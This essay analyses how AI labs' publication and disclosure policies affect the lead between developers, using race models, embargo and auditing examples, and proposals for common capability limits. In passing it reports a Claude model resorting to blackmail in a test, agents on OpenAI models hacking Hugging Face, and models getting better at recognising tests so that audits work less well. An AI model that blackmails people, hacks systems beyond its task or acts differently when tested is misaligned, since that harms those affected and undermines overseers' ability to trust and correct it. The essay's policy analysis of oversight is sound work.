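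Staff moves like Noam Shazeer's and John Jumper's may help leading labs stay close to each other, but they do less to explain how developers in China keep up. Movement between companies and universities may spread knowledge more widely. In the preprint on billion-dollar AI companies, 38 percent of the 1,988 company authors also held posts at universities or research institutes. An increase in such links could help explain a steady lead, but the preprint doesn't show whether they have become more common.

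Meanwhile, trailing developers had new papers to read, including DeepSeek's on R1. The academic literature also grew. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. If Zhipu keeps up with OpenAI partly by reading DeepSeek's papers, then papers are still important for catching up, even though the leader didn't write them. Evidence that leaders published less and kept the same lead therefore can't show that papers in general are unimportant.

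Old papers, such as those on the transformer and scaling laws, also continue to help. A trailing developer that hasn't yet made full use of them may go some time before the lack of newer papers slows it down.

Spending on compute also changed, with a jump at Anthropic between 2025 and 2026. If trailing developers' budgets grew more slowly than the leaders', the lead should have widened even if labs had kept publishing as much as before. Since the lead stayed nearly steady, trailing developers would then have been borrowing more from the leaders than before or using their compute better.

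### Data that could separate the routes

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by tracing individual methods. For each method, they would need to know when a lab first used it, released a model with it and published it, and when each other developer adopted it. They would also need to know how much compute the adopters had, whom they had hired and whether they had trained on the lab's outputs.

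| Route | When other developers should adopt the method | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Soon after publication | Similar methods that the lab kept secret |
| Seeing that a direction works | Soon after a release or announcement, even without a paper | Methods that outsiders couldn't detect in the product |
| Hiring | Soon after someone who knows the method changes jobs | Developers that hired nobody from that lab |
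| Independent discovery | At times unrelated to the other lab's releases, papers or departures | Developers with similar compute but less contact with the lab |

Distillation would produce a different pattern. It can transfer abilities without the method that produced them, so a developer's scores would rise soon after it gained access to a stronger model's outputs, with no matching change in its training methods. If Anthropic blocked one developer's accounts and that developer then fell behind others that still had access, this would be good evidence that distillation had been helping it.

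With enough methods, researchers could estimate the rates in Commey's formula instead of inventing them. If distant developers adopted secret methods at a rate of 0.5 per year and published ones at a rate of 2, publication would cut their average wait by 18 months, from 24 to 6. If close rivals' rates were 2 and 3, their average wait would fall by 2 months, from 6 to 4. But if publication raised the distant developers' rate only to 0.52, they would save about one month, half as much as the close rivals.

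A simple comparison of how quickly published and secret methods spread could still mislead, because labs choose what to publish. They may keep their most valuable methods secret, and rivals work hardest to discover those. Secret methods might then spread quickly too, making publication look less important than it is.

Researchers would therefore want publication dates that don't depend on a method's value, like the dates that the 1999 patent law changed. Google's policy of holding papers until it could use the findings in products might provide some. If two similar methods were ready at the same time, but one was published six months later because its product was delayed for unrelated reasons, researchers could see how fast rivals adopted that method without the paper. The comparison would be imperfect, since rivals can also learn from a product launch that an approach works.

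## What rules for disclosure follow

What labs should publish depends both on who gains from each paper and on whether it is bad for trailing developers to catch up. People who fear a careless race want the leader to have time to spare, while people who fear a few very powerful companies want the lead to shrink.

### Why a short lead could be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c − s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

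A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s − Δ*, so a win is worth at most *s − Δ* to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to challenge the leader as long as

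*(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ*, which simplifies to *s ≤ Δ/e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without provoking a challenge. Its safety is therefore *Δ/e*, capped at 1.

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the time that full precautions take. In Bostrom's earlier example, a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, so a three-month lead counts as 0.5 and a one-year lead as 2.

| Leader's lead over the second team | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
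|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 67% |
| 3 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

In this model, the only lead that affects the chance of disaster is the one over the nearest rival. In the earlier example of a published training method, the paper cut the leader's lead over a distant developer from 12 months to 4, and its lead over a close rival from 3 months to 2. If *e* is 1, the month gained by the close rival raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. The eight months gained by the distant developer don't affect that chance, because it is still in third place. A leader should therefore worry more about what its closest rival can learn than about how much papers help those far behind, though the latter is a common argument for secrecy.

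Distant developers become a problem if papers turn them into serious contenders. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, so with *n* teams the average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1). If *μ* is 0.9 and *e* is 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent with two teams and 85 percent with five.

The model assumes that safety work can only hold a team back. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that a system may need some safety to work at all, in which case no team would drop all its precautions. The model also assumes that the leader can use spare time only to make its AI safer. A real company with a year's lead could use the year to develop new products or get further ahead.

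### Why a long lead could be dangerous

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He objects to the usual response of letting a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier and what the rest of society can see.

Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski thought the real problem was that the company had assumed it had the right to make that decision.

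Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, but the universities that produced many of AI's foundational ideas now have almost no access to the best systems. The race model doesn't include outside scrutiny, because its disaster risk depends only on the winner's own precautions.

In the example above, a paper cuts the leader's lead from three months to two and so raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. If outside readers find mistakes in the lab's work, and correcting them removes a quarter of that risk, it falls back to 50 percent. Any further corrections make publication the safer choice. A quarter seems a lot to expect from one paper about a training method, but less so from a paper about how a safety test can fail. Konwinski doesn't estimate how much risk outside researchers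 could remove.

His remedy is a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He doesn't expect it to match the largest labs' budgets, but thinks a smaller budget might push its researchers toward methods the labs overlook. The proposal is consistent with the evidence on absorptive capacity. If only a few companies have the chips and staff to use new methods, publishing more papers will do little to spread power and could even concentrate it.

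### Five possible rules

Several disclosure rules are meant to let outsiders find a lab's mistakes without helping its rivals catch up. They differ in what labs disclose, to whom and when.

| Rule | What labs disclose | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety work, withhold capability methods | Safety methods and test results | Everyone | When the work is ready |
| Delay publication | Methods of all kinds | Everyone | After a fixed period |
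| Share among leading labs | Threats, test results, safety methods | A few companies | Immediately |
| Report to auditors or governments | Internal evidence on capability and risk | People who have promised confidentiality | On a schedule, or after an incident |
| Publish progress figures on condition that others do | Measures of capability | Everyone | Once other labs agree |

### Publishing safety work only

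The rule that labs should publish safety methods but withhold capability methods appeals most to people who think disclosure mainly helps trailing developers. It protects the leader's advantage while making precautions easier for everyone to take.

Suppose a lab finds a technique that cuts the time for full precautions from six months to three. In the race model, if that lab leads by three months, it can then take every precaution whether or not it publishes, even if *e* is 1. Publication matters if another developer wins unexpectedly, because that developer could then be safer too.

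The rule is hardest to apply when a safety technique also makes models more capable. If the leader is three months ahead and publishing the technique speeds up a close rival by a month, the leader has two months left and time for only two thirds of the precautions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, is a well-known example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it also helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use.

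Research on supervising AI at tasks too difficult for people to check raises the same problem, because better supervision can also improve training. Someone has to decide whether such a paper counts as safety research or as a capability method. If the lab decides, it can withhold anything valuable by calling it a capability method.

Labs don't consistently follow even the easy half of the rule, which is to publish safety work. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. One mundane explanation is that writing a paper takes weeks, and many results seem too small to be worth the effort.

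Labs may also fear bad publicity. In 2025, Anthropic voluntarily reported that a Claude model had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, and much of the news coverage was hostile. A lab that had run the same test and said nothing would have avoided that coverage.

Neither explanation has much to do with protecting a lead. If a safety result wouldn't help a rival build a stronger model, withholding it only leaves other labs to repeat the work or do without it. Rules that require publication would therefore do the most good for this kind of result.

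### Publishing after a delay

Google DeepMind embargoes "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months, according to 2025 reporting by the Financial Times. Under Commey's formula, a delay reduces a paper's value by a larger share for close rivals than for distant developers. Leaders in the race model worry about close rivals, so this rule suits someone who wants to protect the lead and still help outsiders eventually.

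Delaying publication makes less sense if distant developers can't use the paper when it comes out. The paper would then mostly help strong labs that hadn't found the result themselves, and academics who could check it.

The date an embargo starts also makes a big difference. OpenAI had an early form of its reasoning work ten months before it announced o1, so a six-month embargo that began with the announcement would have kept the method secret for 16 months. Google's 2023 policy of waiting to publish a finding until it had used it in a product had no fixed end, so a lab with such a policy could delay publication indefinitely by not launching the product.

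The right length for an embargo may also shrink as research speeds up. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At that pace, a six-month embargo would hold back as much progress as a one-year embargo used to.

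Some findings shouldn't be delayed even six months. A report that a monitoring tool misses dangerous behavior is most useful while people still rely on the tool, so a sensible version of this rule would exempt warnings and delay only methods.

### Sharing among leading labs

If strong developers are best able to use a result, a lab can get much of the benefit of publishing it by telling a few of them. This would inform the labs most likely to build dangerous systems about new precautions without directly informing trailing developers.

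PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Both relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests, but neither had to explain how it trained its models. Anthropic found concerning behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well when testers tried to trick them into ignoring their safety training.

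A few weeks before those results appeared, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools before the release of GPT-5, in breach of its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI called its use standard industry practice. Anthropic still allowed access for safety evaluation, so it evidently thought it could separate testing from competition. It can't separate them completely, because anyone who tests a rival's model thoroughly also learns what the model does well.

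Leading labs also exchange information about attempts to distill their models. They give up little by doing so, since a list of suspicious accounts contains nothing about how to train a model. The exchange also hinders trailing developers that rely on distillation, so it helps leaders regardless of who gains more from published papers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a wider agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the full text isn't public, so it's difficult to tell how much the members share.

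Under the race model, this rule has a weakness. The labs inside the group are each other's nearest rivals, so any capability method they share with each other shrinks the lead that determines how careful the leader can be. Sharing the method with a university far behind the leader would do less damage.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries and joining projects can also build trust, which lowers enmity and could outweigh this. If sharing cuts the leader's lead from three months to two but also lowers enmity, *e*, from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. If enmity stayed at 1, safety would fall to 33 percent.

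Konwinski would see such a group as part of the problem, since its members would decide among themselves what everyone else could know. Competition regulators could also scrutinize the group, particularly if its members agreed on what to withhold from smaller companies.

### Reporting to auditors

If labs had to report only to an auditor, their rivals would get nothing to copy, as long as the auditor kept the information secret. This makes the rule attractive whether published research helps trailing developers or leaders more. It allows less outside correction than publication does, because the auditor's staff are the only outsiders who can look for mistakes.

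METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed example. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.) Between August 12 and October 29, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 staff and studied scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys.

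They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised them. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the previous one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with a lot of uncertainty.

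METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

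McCandlish's worry is plausible. A list of what had sped up Anthropic's research would show rivals which research directions work, and o1 and AlphaFold 2 suggest that well-prepared rivals can make good use of that information. But the same redactions would also protect Anthropic's profits, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Rivals could learn something even from the redacted version. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. A lab that had doubted whether AI could speed up its own research now has a reason to try harder.

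In the audit, METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with nonpublic data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

An auditor can also leak secrets, and one that works with several labs may hold secrets from all of them, which would make it a tempting target for the kinds of theft that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

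### Who controls what auditors publish

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

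The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was for lab employees to watch the evaluators work. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at a second lab at the same time. This restriction might prevent leaks, but it would also stop the same person from comparing two labs' practices.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve full reports, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access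 and protection from retaliation.

On October 15, Anthropic described three tiers of access, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

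Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Withholding the architecture seems reasonable, because an evaluator can probably judge most risks without it and a rival would very much want it.

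Even when outside evaluators have formal rights, a lab can influence their report without vetoing anything, because they want to be invited back. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two organizations said their edits in response to OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outside evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

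A good auditing rule would require auditors to say whether their conclusions depend on material the lab removed. METR has done this for some time. For Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) reviewed the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the company's choices. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that no further redactions were important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can give that report more weight than the November report, in which METR says that key findings rest on evidence it couldn't publish.

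### Trade secrets in the law

Laws can require labs to disclose information, but they usually exempt trade secrets. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and information about the risks of new models. Developers can remove trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets. They must also keep the complete versions for five years.

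The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, distinguishes more clearly between what regulators see and what the public sees. Companies that sign its safety chapter give detailed reports to the EU's AI Office. They also publish summaries when the public needs to know more to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

Both approaches keep the most useful details from competitors, which fits the view that published methods help rivals catch up. Their weak point is the definition of a secret. In its article on the October dispute, Reuters quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said that information labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a rival could use Anthropic's evidence about what was accelerating its research to go faster,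 and a regulator might need the same evidence to decide whether to intervene.

A law could reduce this conflict by letting the developer withhold the evidence from the public but not from the regulator. Similarly, Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version of METR's report. But officials change jobs and governments get hacked, so sharing the evidence with a regulator still makes it more likely to leak.

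### Progress figures and common limits

A lab that publishes progress figures when its rivals do not helps them judge where they stand but learns nothing about their progress. If every lab publishes, each learns about the others' progress. Jakub Pachocki went first by publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures, and he wanted this to lead to an agreement.

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The agreement would name a concrete milestone in advance, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. After reaching it, developers would set the next limit. Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI systems could make a great many discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects today's main methods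 of auditing models to work less well on the next generation, which will be better at recognizing tests.

Labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and a limit on perplexity would account for that progress where a limit on compute would not. But a lab could stop just short of the perplexity limit in pretraining, then make its model more capable through later training or by letting it reason for longer. This is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements as well.

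Without the limits, publishing the figures could make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know only their own capability with teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (*e* = 1), skill matters more (*μ* = 2) | 33% | 42% |
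| Milder rivals (*e* = 0.5), skill matters less (*μ* = 0.5) | 78% | 67% |

In the model, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a careless team wins only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. The risk is lowest when no team knows even its own capability, but a lab could hardly arrange that.

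Common limits would change the race. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could agree to take more precautions than competition would otherwise allow, and published figures would help each team check that the others were keeping to the agreement. But perplexity measures only a model's capability, so it could show that a lab had crossed a limit but not that it had skipped its safety tests.

The figures alone contain no method, so trailing developers gain little from them. A limit could help those developers a lot, because it stops the leader first. In the earlier example from Gan's model, a follower that was three months behind and borrowed 80 percent of its progress would catch up six months after the leader stopped. If the monitoring milestone took a year to reach, the leader would lose its lead before it could resume. A leader would agree to such a limit only if it cared more about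 the milestone than about staying ahead, or expected its rivals to reach the same limit soon anyway.

The agreement also has to include the developers most likely to win. Besides its legal quiet period, Anthropic had reason to hesitate because, as Mowshowitz explains, it could be sued over a number it had left out of its share prospectus. The prospectus also says Amodei's call to slow the frontier doesn't describe the company's own development or release timelines.

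Mowshowitz suggests that labs could start by publishing how their scores change from one model to the next. Those changes would show whether a lab was accelerating even if labs used different test sets, though a lab could still choose test data that made its progress look slower. If labs fear going first, an auditor could collect the figures in confidence and publish them all on the same day, once enough labs had taken part. No lab would then have to reveal its position to rivals that disclosed nothing.
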